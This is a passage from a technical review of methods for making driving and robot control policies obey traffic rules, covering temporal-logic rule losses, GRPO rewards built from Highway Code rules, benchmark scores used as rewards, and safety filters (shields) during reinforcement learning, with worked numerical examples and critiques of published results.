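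*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) presents STLCG, a program that computes these gradients for any STL formula by turning it into a graph of simple operations. For the gap rule, the graph subtracts 26 metres from each gap and takes the minimum of the results. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule to multiply the derivatives along the graph, from the robustness back to every gap and into the network that produced the path.

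The exact minimum gives a poor gradient because it depends on only one moment. The table shows how much the robustness of the gap example rises per metre of extra gap at each moment. The smoothed rows use the logarithmic formula from the reward section.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 6 m | 2 m | −1 m | 1 m |
| Exact minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoothed, β = 1 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
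| Smoothed, β = 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the exact minimum, training corrects only the third moment. With β = 1, it also slightly widens the gap at the fourth, where the car has one metre to spare. Practitioners often start with a small β and raise it during training, so that early gradients affect many moments and later ones reflect the actual rule.

Another smooth version averages the margins, weighting each margin m in proportion to e^(−βm). This average is never below the true minimum, whereas the logarithmic formula is never above it. If the third gap were 25.9 metres, the car would still break the rule, but the weighted average with β = 1 would be +0.34. A policy trained on this average could reach a rule loss of zero while still following too closely.

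STLCG processes a drive one step at a time, from end to beginning, which is slow for long drives. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a single operation on a table. The program copies the sequence of margins once for each moment, hides the entries outside the rule's time window, and computes all the minima at once. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time for six test formulas by around 85% in one software library and 95% in another. The exception was a formula with "until", which took about nine times as long on an ordinary processor in one of the libraries, because its table grows with the cube of the drive's length.

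The change also removes an error caused by applying the weighted average step by step, where each step further dilutes the values processed first. STLCG starts at the end of the drive, so without the change, a breach in the last few seconds would produce too weak a correction.

STLCG++ can also compute gradients for the time limits in a rule. A developer could use these gradients to learn the recovery time after a cut-in from recorded drives instead of guessing it. But an optimiser that can adjust a rule may make it easier to satisfy, which is acceptable for a preference but not for a limit set by law. In one planning example, a robot had to stay in a target region for a period that the optimiser could change. The optimiser shortened the period from 68% of the trajectory to 47%, even though the objective included a term that favoured longer periods.

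Even a good gradient does not guarantee compliance. Kapoor and colleagues used robustness to steer a trained diffusion model as it generated paths by gradually removing noise. Only 52% of the paths satisfied one formula and 63% another. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so these results do not show how well a rule loss works in training.

### Balancing the rule against the demonstration

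With a rule loss, the network minimises

L = L_imitation + η · L_rule,

where η sets the weight of the rule. The rule loss is usually zero when the path satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the breach. A policy therefore gains nothing by keeping 60 metres where 26 are enough, and the demonstration determines the rest.

With a squared imitation loss and a linear rule loss, the weight η limits how far the rule can move the plan away from the demonstration. Suppose a human driver's gap is s metres too short at one moment, and the policy plans a position d metres further back. Until the gap is long enough, the total loss is d² + η(s − d), which is lowest at d = η/2. For η = 2, the plan moves back by one metre. This fixes a gap that was one metre too short, but a gap that was 10 metres too short is still 9 metres too short. Correcting the worst driving in the recordings therefore requires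 the largest weight. Squaring the rule loss as well would remove two thirds of any shortfall at η = 2, but no finite weight would remove all of it.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested such a loss on robot movements. Their network received the positions of the robot and nearby objects and produced the parameters of a smooth path from start to goal. They generated random curves as demonstrations and added one of four rules, with η = 1:

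| Rule | Distance from demonstration, without and with rule loss | Rule loss, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle | 0.0046 → 0.0127 | 0.0695 → 0.0003 |
| Visit two points | 0.0035 → 0.0228 | 0.1257 → 0.0228 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0048 → 0.0079 | 0.0272 → 0.0002 |
| Stay below a speed | 0.0040 → 0.0045 | 0.0098 → 0.0090 |

The distances are mean squared errors. The network almost completely minimised the rule loss for the obstacle and the band, but it reduced the speed rule's loss by only 8%. Innes and Ramamoorthy nevertheless conclude that it almost completely minimised the loss in all four cases, though they report that the speed rule was the hardest to optimise. The network reduced the speed a little by cutting corners, which shortened the path.

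In these tests, each network only had to adapt a demonstration it had trained on. Another test used 100 training demonstrations and 20 new situations. The loss for avoiding the obstacle was 0.0272 with the rule and 0.0605 without it. Training with an adversary, which changed every input by up to 0.01 in the direction most likely to cause a breach, reduced the loss further to 0.0192. The improvement was proportionally largest for the band, where the loss fell from 0.0022 to 0.0002, perhaps because few of the training curves left the band and the adversary supplied the missing examples. These are average losses, so they don't show how many of the paths kept the rule throughout.

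Innes and Ramamoorthy also had a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. People controlling the robot remotely tended to tip the cup too early, so the researchers added the rule that the cup must stay upright until it is close to the container. The rule loss fell from 0.083 to 0.004, but the path's distance from the demonstration rose from 0.003 to 0.029.

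The robot kept the cup steadier and tipped it later, but it also moved the cup close to the container earlier. An "if … then" rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false, and the robot reduced the loss partly by making the condition false sooner. This is harmless when a robot pours ducks, but in traffic, a policy could reduce the loss for "if the van is in my lane, keep the safe gap" by changing lanes. Innes and Ramamoorthy do not report how many ducks the robot spilled, so the experiment shows that the movement changed but not whether the robot poured better.

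The margin by which a driving policy satisfies a rule also depends on other road users. Imitation learning data includes their recorded movements, so a program can compute the distance between the policy's predicted path and, for example, the actual position of a van ahead. Because the recorded van does not react to the policy, a loss based on this distance can train the policy to drop back but would be a poor guide for merging into a gap that another driver has to open.

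### Predicting the light and the stop line

A policy that only learns to copy paths can get a low average loss without learning which light applies at a junction or where to stop, because most recorded driving is at a steady speed. In the recordings that Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used for *RedLight-VLA*, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and starting from rest about 2.8%.

One paper makes two additions to a vision-language-action (VLA) policy that predicts the car's path over the next five seconds from front-camera images, past motion and a route. The first is a set of extra labels. Three extra tokens pass through the language model with the image tokens, and small networks then predict the labels from them. From one token, they predict whether a traffic light applies to the car and whether it is red or green. From the other two, they predict whether there is a stop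 line, and its distance and angle. The part of the model that predicts the path can also use these tokens.

The labels come from the car's existing perception software, so nobody has to annotate the recordings by hand. They describe the facts a rule depends on, but training doesn't use a rule evaluator. The network can therefore learn from the labels that a light is red, but it has to learn from the recorded drivers that red means stop.

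The second addition gives more weight to frames in which the human is about to brake or accelerate strongly. A frame counts as hard braking if the deceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared at any step. The weights go up to 15, and the program rescales them to average 1. If hard-braking frames had a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 1, the hard-braking frames' share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 13%, and the weight of an ordinary frame would fall to 0.88 after rescaling. The weighting does not distinguish a stop at a red light from an emergency stop behind a lorry, so it is not a rule signal either.

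Sudhakar and colleagues trained four variants on about 1.65 million frames of real driving. "Crosses at red" is the share of eligible frames in which the predicted path crosses the stop line while the human driver stays behind it. "Stops at green" is the share in which the predicted speed falls below 1 metre per second while the human drives on. The path errors are average distances between the predicted and human paths over three seconds.

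| Variant | Crosses at red | Stops at green | Speed error at the line | Path error, lights or stop lines | Path error, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s | 0.274 m | 0.268 m |
| Weights only | – | – | – | 0.264 m | 0.259 m |
| Labels only | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s | 0.255 m | 0.252 m |
| Both | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s | 0.247 m | 0.241 m |

The labels seem to have made the policy more cautious at lights in general. It crossed the line at red in 5 fewer of every 1,000 eligible frames (6.8%, down from 7.3%), but it stopped at green in 7 or 8 more. A policy that had become better at telling the two colours apart should have improved on both. These are single results without error margins, so the drop in red-light crossings could be partly chance.

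Path errors fell by about 10% both where there was a light or stop line and where there was neither. If the labels worked mainly by teaching the policy about lights, errors should have fallen more where there was a light or stop line. Predicting lights and lines may have helped the network represent road scenes better, which would be useful but would have little to do with traffic rules.

On new frames, the tokens matched the perception software on whether a light was present in 95% of cases and on its colour in 94%. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model uses the tokens when it predicts a path. A direct test would be to change a token from red to green and check whether the model then predicts that the car drives on.

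The variant with only the extra weight on braking was not scored on the three measures at lights, so it is unclear whether that weight would have reduced red-light crossings without labels. With both the weight and the labels, the policy needed only 75% of the training recordings to beat the baseline on path error, crossings at red and speed at the line, but it still stopped at green more often than the baseline.

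### Reinforcing the better of several actions

A rule loss needs a differentiable evaluator, but many evaluators only output whether an action satisfies the rules. That is still enough to compare several actions that the policy proposes for the same situation, an approach researchers adopted from language model training.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the advantage of action i is

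Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε),

where R₁, R₂, … are the rewards of all the actions in the group, std is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm limits how much the probability of an action can change in one update. It doesn't need a critic network, because the group's average shows what reward is normal in that situation.

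Subtracting the average also makes difficult scenes comparable with easy ones. If every action near a badly parked lorry scores poorly, the least bad one still has a positive advantage. But if all the actions break the rule, the penalty is the same for each and cancels out, so the policy learns nothing about the rule from that scene.

### Three Highway Code rules as a reward

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used this method to teach a VLA policy three rules from the UK Highway Code:

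| Rule | Requirement in the evaluator |
|---|---|
| 125, safe speed | Drive no faster than the lowest of four limits, for the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility. |
| 126, following distance | Keep a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. |
| H, hierarchy of road users | Slow down when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority, for example at a zebra crossing. |

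The numbers are the researchers' own interpretation of the Code. Because the evaluator uses only the largest factor, the effects of hazards do not combine. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, then on a wet road in fog the evaluator still just doubles it.

The policy is a model with two billion parameters that receives a front-camera image, the car's state as text and a navigation instruction. It outputs a throttle value from 0 to 1, a steering value from −1 to 1, and a written explanation. Dagda and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on expert examples, with about 20,000 images from CARLA. The expert was a programmed driver that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

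In the RL stage, the policy proposed four actions per scene by adding random variation to its output. The evaluator then scored each action as follows:

1. A separate vision-language model reads the image and decides which predicates are true, such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian is waiting to cross".
2. A logic program uses them to work out which rules apply and with what thresholds.
3. A simple model of vehicle motion projects where the car will be, and how fast, shortly after the action.
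4. Each rule receives +1 if the car keeps it, −1 if the car breaks it and 0 if it does not apply.

The reward for action a, when the expert's action was a*, is

R = (sum of scores) / n + 0.05 · (rules kept) / n − ‖a − a*‖²,

where n is the number of rules that apply. The last term is an imitation penalty, equal to the squared difference in throttle plus the squared difference in steering.

If all three rules apply and the car follows them, the rule part of the reward is 3/3 + 0.05 = 1.05. If it breaks one, the rule part is 1/3 + 0.05 · 2/3 = 0.367. The compliant action scores higher unless its imitation penalty is larger by more than 0.683. If the expert drives on at a throttle of 0.8 while a pedestrian is waiting, releasing the throttle completely adds a penalty of 0.64, so complying still scores higher. If the expert's throttle is above about 0.83, copying the expert and breaking the rule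 scores higher.

The penalty for breaking a rule also depends on how many rules apply at the time. Breaking one rule carries a penalty of 2.05 if it is the only one that applies, 1.025 if two apply and 0.683 if three apply. A car that fails to slow for a pedestrian therefore receives a smaller penalty when it is also following another vehicle, although the pedestrian is in no less danger.

For a full group, suppose the expert's throttle is 0.6, all three rules apply, and the car slows down enough only at a throttle of 0.3 or less. If it keeps the other two rules and steers like the expert, the four rewards and advantages are:

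| Throttle | Rule part | Imitation penalty | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.367 | 0.00 | 0.367 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.01 | 0.357 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The policy moves towards the gentlest action that still counts as slowing down.

Now suppose the random variation is smaller and the four values are 0.6, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.5. All four break the rule, so only the imitation penalty distinguishes them. The rewards differ by at most 0.01, but dividing by their small standard deviation produces advantages of 0.80, 0.70, 0.18 and −1.68. The update discourages 0.5, the action closest to slowing down, more strongly than the previous update encouraged compliance.

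Dagda and colleagues compared GRPO with two variants. GDPO normalises the rule part and the imitation penalty separately before combining them. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage of the slowest action in the second group would be only −0.007. That could explain why Dr. GRPO learned to yield more reliably than the other two. But their Dr. GRPO runs also left out a penalty that the other two had for moving away from the SFT policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

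### What the fine-tuned policies did

The test used about 3,600 held-out images from CARLA. Rule scores range from −1, if the policy broke the rule every time the rule applied, to +1, if the policy never broke it.

| Measure | SFT only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
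| Yielding | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

After SFT, the policy never slowed down when it had to give way, and after training with Dr. GRPO it always did. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%. The pass rates of the three RL methods differed by less than the reported variation of 0.5 points across training runs.

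Following distance hardly improved. The violation rate for this rule fluctuated between 8% and 16% throughout training. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the many outside influences on the gap, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead.

Scoring the rule as pass or fail may be another reason. If the evaluator looks half a second ahead, even braking at 8 metres per second squared increases the gap by only one metre compared with holding the speed. A car that is 10 metres too close therefore fails with all four actions, and the rule has no effect on their advantages. Scoring how far the car falls short of the required gap would still rank the action that restores the gap fastest above the others.

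Dr. GRPO's policy also drove more cautiously. On straight stretches, 38.7% of its actions counted as braking, compared with about 30% for the other two methods, and acceleration fell from around 10% to 4%. The reward contains no term for progress, and slowing down helps with all three rules, so only the imitation penalty discourages the car from braking too much. (The policy has no brake output, only a throttle, and Dagda and colleagues do not explain when an action counts as braking.)

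An open-loop test can't show whether this caution is excessive. The policy predicted only the next five time steps from each recorded scene, so its rule scores would not drop if the car slowed for a pedestrian and never started again.

The policy was trained and tested with the same evaluator. If the vision-language model misses a pedestrian, the yielding rule does not apply in training or in the test, and the policy can drive on without a penalty. CARLA can supply the true road conditions and pedestrian positions, so scoring the test with those would have been a relatively easy independent check.

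### Where the higher pass rate came from

The overall pass rate is a poor measure of yielding. The SFT policy failed every yielding check, yet its overall violation rate was only 7.1%, so few of the checks can have concerned yielding. If the overall rate pools all the checks that applied, the published scores imply that about 75% concerned speed, 24% following distance and 1% yielding. On this rough estimate, the speed rule contributed about 3 points of the 4.7-point rise in the pass rate, the yielding rule about 1, and the following-distance rule the rest.

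Most of the speed violations were on icy roads. The SFT policy already obeyed the speed rule every time in wet weather and 98.4% of the time in poor visibility. But Dagda and colleagues describe the weather in their data as clear or rainy, and don't say where the icy roads came from. The vision-language model may have misclassified some wet roads as icy. If so, much of the improvement would be the policy learning to slow down in scenes that the evaluator mislabeled.

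The SFT baseline was also weak. Its average throttle error was 47.4% of the full range, while a policy that always pressed the pedal halfway would never be off by more than 50%. RL reduced the average error to about 20%. Because the imitation penalty encourages this reduction, part of the improvement in rule compliance may come from 15 more rounds of learning to copy the expert.

A run with the imitation penalty alone would have tested this explanation, but the study has no such run. The closest evidence is an ablation in which Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO policy with one rule missing from the reward:

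| Rules in the reward | Yielding violations | Speed violations | Following-distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

When trained without the speed rule in its reward, the policy broke the speed limit in 0.2% of cases, compared with 4% after SFT. Either the imitation penalty or the other two rules were therefore enough to teach it safe speeds.

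Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers, but their results support this for following distance and not for yielding. Following-distance violations rose only when they removed the following-distance rule. Yielding violations rose whichever rule they removed, and removing the speed rule raised them almost as much as removing the yielding rule.

This is more surprising because the reward averages the rules, so removing the speed rule gives each remaining rule more weight and should have strengthened the signal to yield. A possible explanation is that all three rules reward slowing down, and a policy trained on only two slows down less overall. If so, part of what looks like yielding is a general tendency to drive slowly.

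The percentages in the ablation also need caution, because the study does not state what they are percentages of. A following-distance score of 0.80 means the policy broke the rule in about 10% of the frames where it applied, but the ablation gives 5.9% for the same combination of rules. If the ablation counts only frames where a rule applies, the policy trained without the yielding rule still yielded 94% of the time, compared with never after SFT. Most of the improvement would then have come from something other than that rule. If the ablation counts all frames, the 6.1% with yielding violations could include most or all of the scenes that required yielding, and the rule would have been essential.

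### Benchmark scores as rewards

Developers who don't want to write their own evaluator can fine-tune with either version of NAVSIM's score. Yang and colleagues say such rule-based rewards take little compute and are easy to reproduce.

Suppose a policy proposes four paths for the same scene, and all four avoid at-fault collisions and are comfortable. The PDM score then gives:

| Path | Progress | Time to collision | Stays on the road | Score | Minus group average |
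|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8 | 1 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Close to another car | 1.0 | 0 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Over the kerb | 1.0 | 1 | No | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Training would make the steady and slow paths more likely and the path over the kerb less likely. The path that comes too close to another car gets no correction from this group because its score equals the group's average, which the path over the kerb pulls down. The advantage of a path that comes too close therefore depends on which other paths the policy proposes.

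Optimising the test score usually raises it, as with the version of CaRL tuned to nuPlan, but a higher score is little evidence that the policy follows rules the score leaves out. The first version of NAVSIM's score ignores red lights, so fine-tuning on it would reinforce a path that runs a red light and gains progress more than a path that stops.

Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or the car yields at the right moment. Some researchers therefore combine rules with learned reward models, and others also compare each path with the one the human drove. DriveDPO combines rule-based safety scores with similarity to the human path, then trains on pairs of paths to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The similarity score can partly make up for a missing rule. If no rule covers red lights, for example, a path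 that runs one still scores badly on similarity wherever the recorded driver stopped.

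## Blocking rule-breaking actions during training

When a rule enters training only through the reward, the learner usually has to break it many times before learning to follow it. An action filter checks each action before the vehicle executes it, so a correct filter prevents violations even early in training, when the policy acts almost at random. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea from formal methods, where a "shield" monitors a finished system and corrects its outputs.

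### Computing the permitted actions

A filter that blocked only the action that directly breaks a rule would often act too late. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the filter forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

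They compute such limits in three steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, and write a second automaton that describes how the environment can respond to each action. This model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the environment might really do.
2. Combine the two and find every state from which the controller can avoid a breach forever, whatever the environment does within the model.
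3. At each moment, permit only the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

By construction, every state found in the second step has at least one permitted action. The combined automaton for the tank has 602 states, and building the filter took less than a second.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines the masked policy as

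π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where S is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability of the permitted actions. If a policy speeds up with probability 0.6, holds its speed with 0.3 and brakes with 0.1, and the filter forbids speeding up, the new probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If the filter permits nothing, a default policy takes over.

The chosen action is also the executed one, so training credits that action. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the best action available in the next state, so it should also be changed to consider only permitted actions there. Otherwise, its value estimates can include future reward from actions that the filter will block.

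With replacement, the filter substitutes another action when the policy proposes a forbidden one. The training algorithm determines which of the two actions should be stored to learn from. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) requires them to store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any recorded action, so they can store either the proposed action or the substitute.

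Suppose an on-policy learner proposes speeding up 90% of the time and braking 10% of the time, and the filter makes the car brake in every case. The critic predicted a return of 0.5, but the actual return is 0.2, so the advantage is −0.3 whichever action the policy proposed. If training attributes the return to the proposed action, the updates cancel out on average, which is right because the choice made no difference. If training attributes it to braking every time, the updates make braking less likely, so the policy proposes speeding up even more often.

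Projection replaces a proposed action with the closest permitted one, which suits continuous actions such as acceleration. If the policy proposes +2 metres per second squared and the highest permitted value is −1, the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Every proposal above −1 has the same result, so crediting the proposal with the ordinary reward does not train the policy to lower it. Subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the correction favours proposals closer to the permitted range. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with a benchmark, compares four options: crediting the proposal with the ordinary reward, crediting it with the penalised reward, crediting the executed action, and combining the last two.

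A penalty can also make the policy worse at its task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The learner could rank three actions, and the filter executed the first permitted one. Only the version with three actions and no penalty found the best route. In the same study, a simulated car had to drive around a block. The unfiltered car was still crashing at the end of training, while the filtered car learned faster and never crashed.

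### Collision regulations on the open sea

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, applied masking to a simulated container ship. The international collision regulations at sea (COLREGS) say which of two vessels has to give way and how. Krasowski and Althoff wrote these rules in temporal logic and turned them into a statechart, a diagram of states and transitions that determines what the ship may do:

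| Situation | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| No risk of collision | Any of 7 accelerations combined with any of 7 turning rates |
| The other vessel has to give way | Hold course and speed |
| Crossing or head-on, own ship has to give way | Turn right by at least 20 degrees, if a search confirms that the manoeuvre ends the risk |
| Overtaking | The same, with the side depending on the other vessel's heading |
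| Emergency | Hand over to a programmed emergency controller |

The emergency rule has the highest priority and the duty to hold course the lowest. For the manoeuvres in between, the filter assumes that the other vessel keeps its course and speed. To detect an emergency, it uses set-based prediction, which computes every position the other vessel could reach in the next 180 seconds. With the assumed maximum acceleration of 0.045 metres per second squared, the other vessel could end up about 730 metres from where it would be at constant speed. If the ship's path overlaps the set of reachable positions, the emergency controller takes over.

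Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of agent, with ten training runs each. The first was rewarded only for reaching the goal efficiently without colliding. The second also had a reward term based on the regulations. The third was trained with both that term and the filter. They tested all the agents on 600 constructed encounters and 49 from recorded traffic off the US coast. They tested the first two kinds both with and without the filter.

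| Agent | Filter in test | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run | Reached goal, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% |
| Rule-informed reward | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% |
| Plain reward | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% |
| Rule-informed reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% |
| Trained with filter | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% |

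All figures except those in the last column are for the constructed encounters. The violation count includes every 10-second step in which the ship failed to hold its course when required, so one long lapse can count many times. It also includes every encounter in which the ship failed to give way properly.

The filter guaranteed zero violations in advance, because it enforces the same formal rules that the test checks. The zero collisions are better evidence, since the proof does not rule out every collision. In recorded traffic, though, even the unfiltered agents collided in only 2 of 490 runs (0.41%).

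Adding the filter to agents trained without it roughly halved the share of constructed encounters in which the ship reached its goal. Krasowski and Althoff think the filter took these agents into situations they had rarely or never seen in training. The agent trained with the filter had practised in those situations and reached the goal almost as often as the unfiltered agents. In recorded traffic, which was less critical, adding the filter after training made little difference.

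The experiment is weaker evidence about how filters compare with penalties. The rule-informed reward penalises the ship according to the other vessel's distance, bearing and speed of approach, but doesn't check whether the ship made the required turn. A penalty computed from the statechart would have been a stronger baseline. The ship also lost only 50 points for a collision, the same number it gained for reaching the goal, so a larger penalty might have prevented some of the collisions.

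### What the guarantee rests on

The proof shows that the ship obeys the formulas, but it doesn't establish that the formulas capture the regulations. The regulations require a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision but don't define what this means. Without a definition, Krasowski and Althoff designed an emergency manoeuvre that seemed sensible to them but could not formally verify it.

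It also assumes that other traffic behaves as the model allows and that the ship measures the other vessel's position and speed without error. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something the model excludes, the filter enters a state in which it permits every action.

A permitted action must also exist at every moment. With three vessels, the regulations can require a ship to hold its course for one and turn for another, so Krasowski and Althoff consider only two vessels. Even with two, they had to tune the rules' time limits and thresholds by hand so that the ship could always comply, and they leave proving that it always can to future work.

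*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes sure that an action is always available by comparing risks. The filter permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where risk is the probability of a breach within a fixed number of steps and δ is between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes this test. With δ = 0.5, the filter permits actions with up to a 2% risk when the safest has 1%. But when the safest has a 40% risk, the filter permits actions with up to 80%. The policy never runs out of actions, but the filter no longer guarantees that it keeps the rule.

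### Several expert networks on a highway

Vehicles that force their way into the lane test these assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter with a reward machine that rewards speed only while the car keeps safe distances. The car can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. At each step, a program checks the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, and a 16-row table lists the permitted actions for each combination of results.

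Yan and colleagues trained up to 11 networks instead of masking a single one. One network can choose any of the four actions, four can choose from three actions each, and six can choose from two each. If the filter rejects the first network's choice, a network that excludes that action chooses next. This repeats until the filter accepts a choice or only one action is left.

Each network stores a result for training only when the car executes that network's choice. The first network therefore gets no training example from a rejected proposal, so training doesn't directly discourage it from making that proposal again. The printed algorithm also estimates future reward from each network's full set of actions, including ones that the filter may block in the next state.

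The table shows results from CARLA. In the adversarial tests, other cars sometimes forced their way into the lane.

| Method | No collision, two lanes | No collision, two lanes, adversarial | Took the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Constrained RL | 96.9% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| IDM takes over when RL is unsafe | 89.1% | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| One filtered network | 100% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
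| One filtered network with mappings | 100% | 87.5% | 50.2% |
| Several filtered networks with mappings | 100% | 92.9% | 80.2% |

The mappings adapt the two-lane rules to other road layouts. Among other things, they treat a vehicle near the lane marking as if it were in both lanes. In the adversarial test, they accounted for most of the improvement over a single filtered network. The extra networks helped more with taking the exit.

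Yan and colleagues conclude that their method stays collision-free in training and deployment, but their results support this only for normal traffic. With forced lane changes, 7.1% of drives on two lanes and 13.4% on several lanes ended in a collision. The safe distance protects the car if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, but a vehicle that cuts in can immediately make the gap too short. If all four gaps are too short, the table allows the car only to hold its current speed, which may be the least bad option but isn't safe.

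The conditions were also mild for a highway. The car could drive at most 36 km/h, the surrounding traffic started at 18 to 22 km/h, and the program read all positions directly from the simulator.

### Switching the filter off

Neither the ship study nor the highway study tested its filtered policy without the filter. A learner that never experiences a breach may not learn to avoid one, and the way training treats blocked actions affects how likely this is. Suppose a car is at the minimum gap, the filter makes it brake, and braking earns a return of 1:

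| Treatment of "speed up" | Learned value of "speed up" | Learned value of "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | No data | 1 |
| Replaced, credited with the full return | 1 | 1 |
| Replaced, credited with the return minus 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With masking, the network has to estimate the value of speeding up from similar situations. If speeding up earned a high reward when the gap was slightly longer, the estimate may be high. With full credit, speeding up and braking have equal value, so training doesn't favor braking, and only the penalty trains the policy to brake by itself.

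An agent trained behind a filter doesn't need to learn to avoid danger itself, as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such an agent converges to the best safe performance, provided that the filter prevents every violation, blocks no more than necessary and stays on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the filter on after training even when they penalise the agent for proposing unsafe actions, because a penalty cannot guarantee that the final policy is safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a tool for grid worlds, lists as a benefit that the agent is "freed to focus on learning the task" instead of discovering how to avoid danger.

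*Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent that has come to depend on the filter may perform badly if the filter is removed. This may be because filtered agents rarely get into dangerous positions and so get little practice escaping them. Direct tests of removing the filter seem rare, and their results are mixed.

*ShieldNN* (2020) used a filter to keep simulated cars away from obstacles and tested the cars with the filter on and off. Cars trained with the filter hit the kerb more often, in both training and testing, than cars trained without it. The filter's safety condition was based on the distance to obstacles, so steering away from one may have pushed the car towards the kerb.

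Switching the filter off gradually may help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) predicts the same dependence when the filter is suddenly removed, and proposes applying it only with some probability. If that probability is 90%, about one in ten forbidden actions goes through, and the learner receives the real penalty. This allows some of the breaches that the filter was meant to prevent, so it suits simulation or rules that a learner can break without serious harm.

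The best evidence that a policy can do without its filter comes from robots. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a control barrier function, a safety margin h that must not shrink too fast. The usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. If a robot is 2 metres outside an obstacle's safety zone and α is 0.5 per second, it may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At half a metre, the limit is 0.25. During training, a filter enforces the condition and the reward also favours actions that satisfy it. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot trained this way then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. Because its training combined the filter with a safety reward, its success doesn't show that a filter alone would have taught it the same behaviour.

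## What learners acquire from rules and where it carries over

A policy that still keeps a rule after its filter has gone must have learned something, but it may not have learned the rule. Suppose a car trains on the two-second rule in traffic where the gap never falls below 30 metres. It could learn the rule itself and match its speed to the gap. It could learn a habit, such as never driving faster than 15 metres per second, which keeps the rule in every training scene. Or it could come to depend on the scorer, and keep its distance only because an action filter or a rule evaluator takes part in each decision. All three cars get a perfect score in training, but they behave differently elsewhere:

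| What the car has learned | Gap of 20 m | Empty motorway | Scorer switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Slows to 10 m/s | Speeds up | Keeps the rule |
| A habit | Stays at 15 m/s and breaks the rule | Stays at 15 m/s | Keeps the rule if gaps are at least 30 m |
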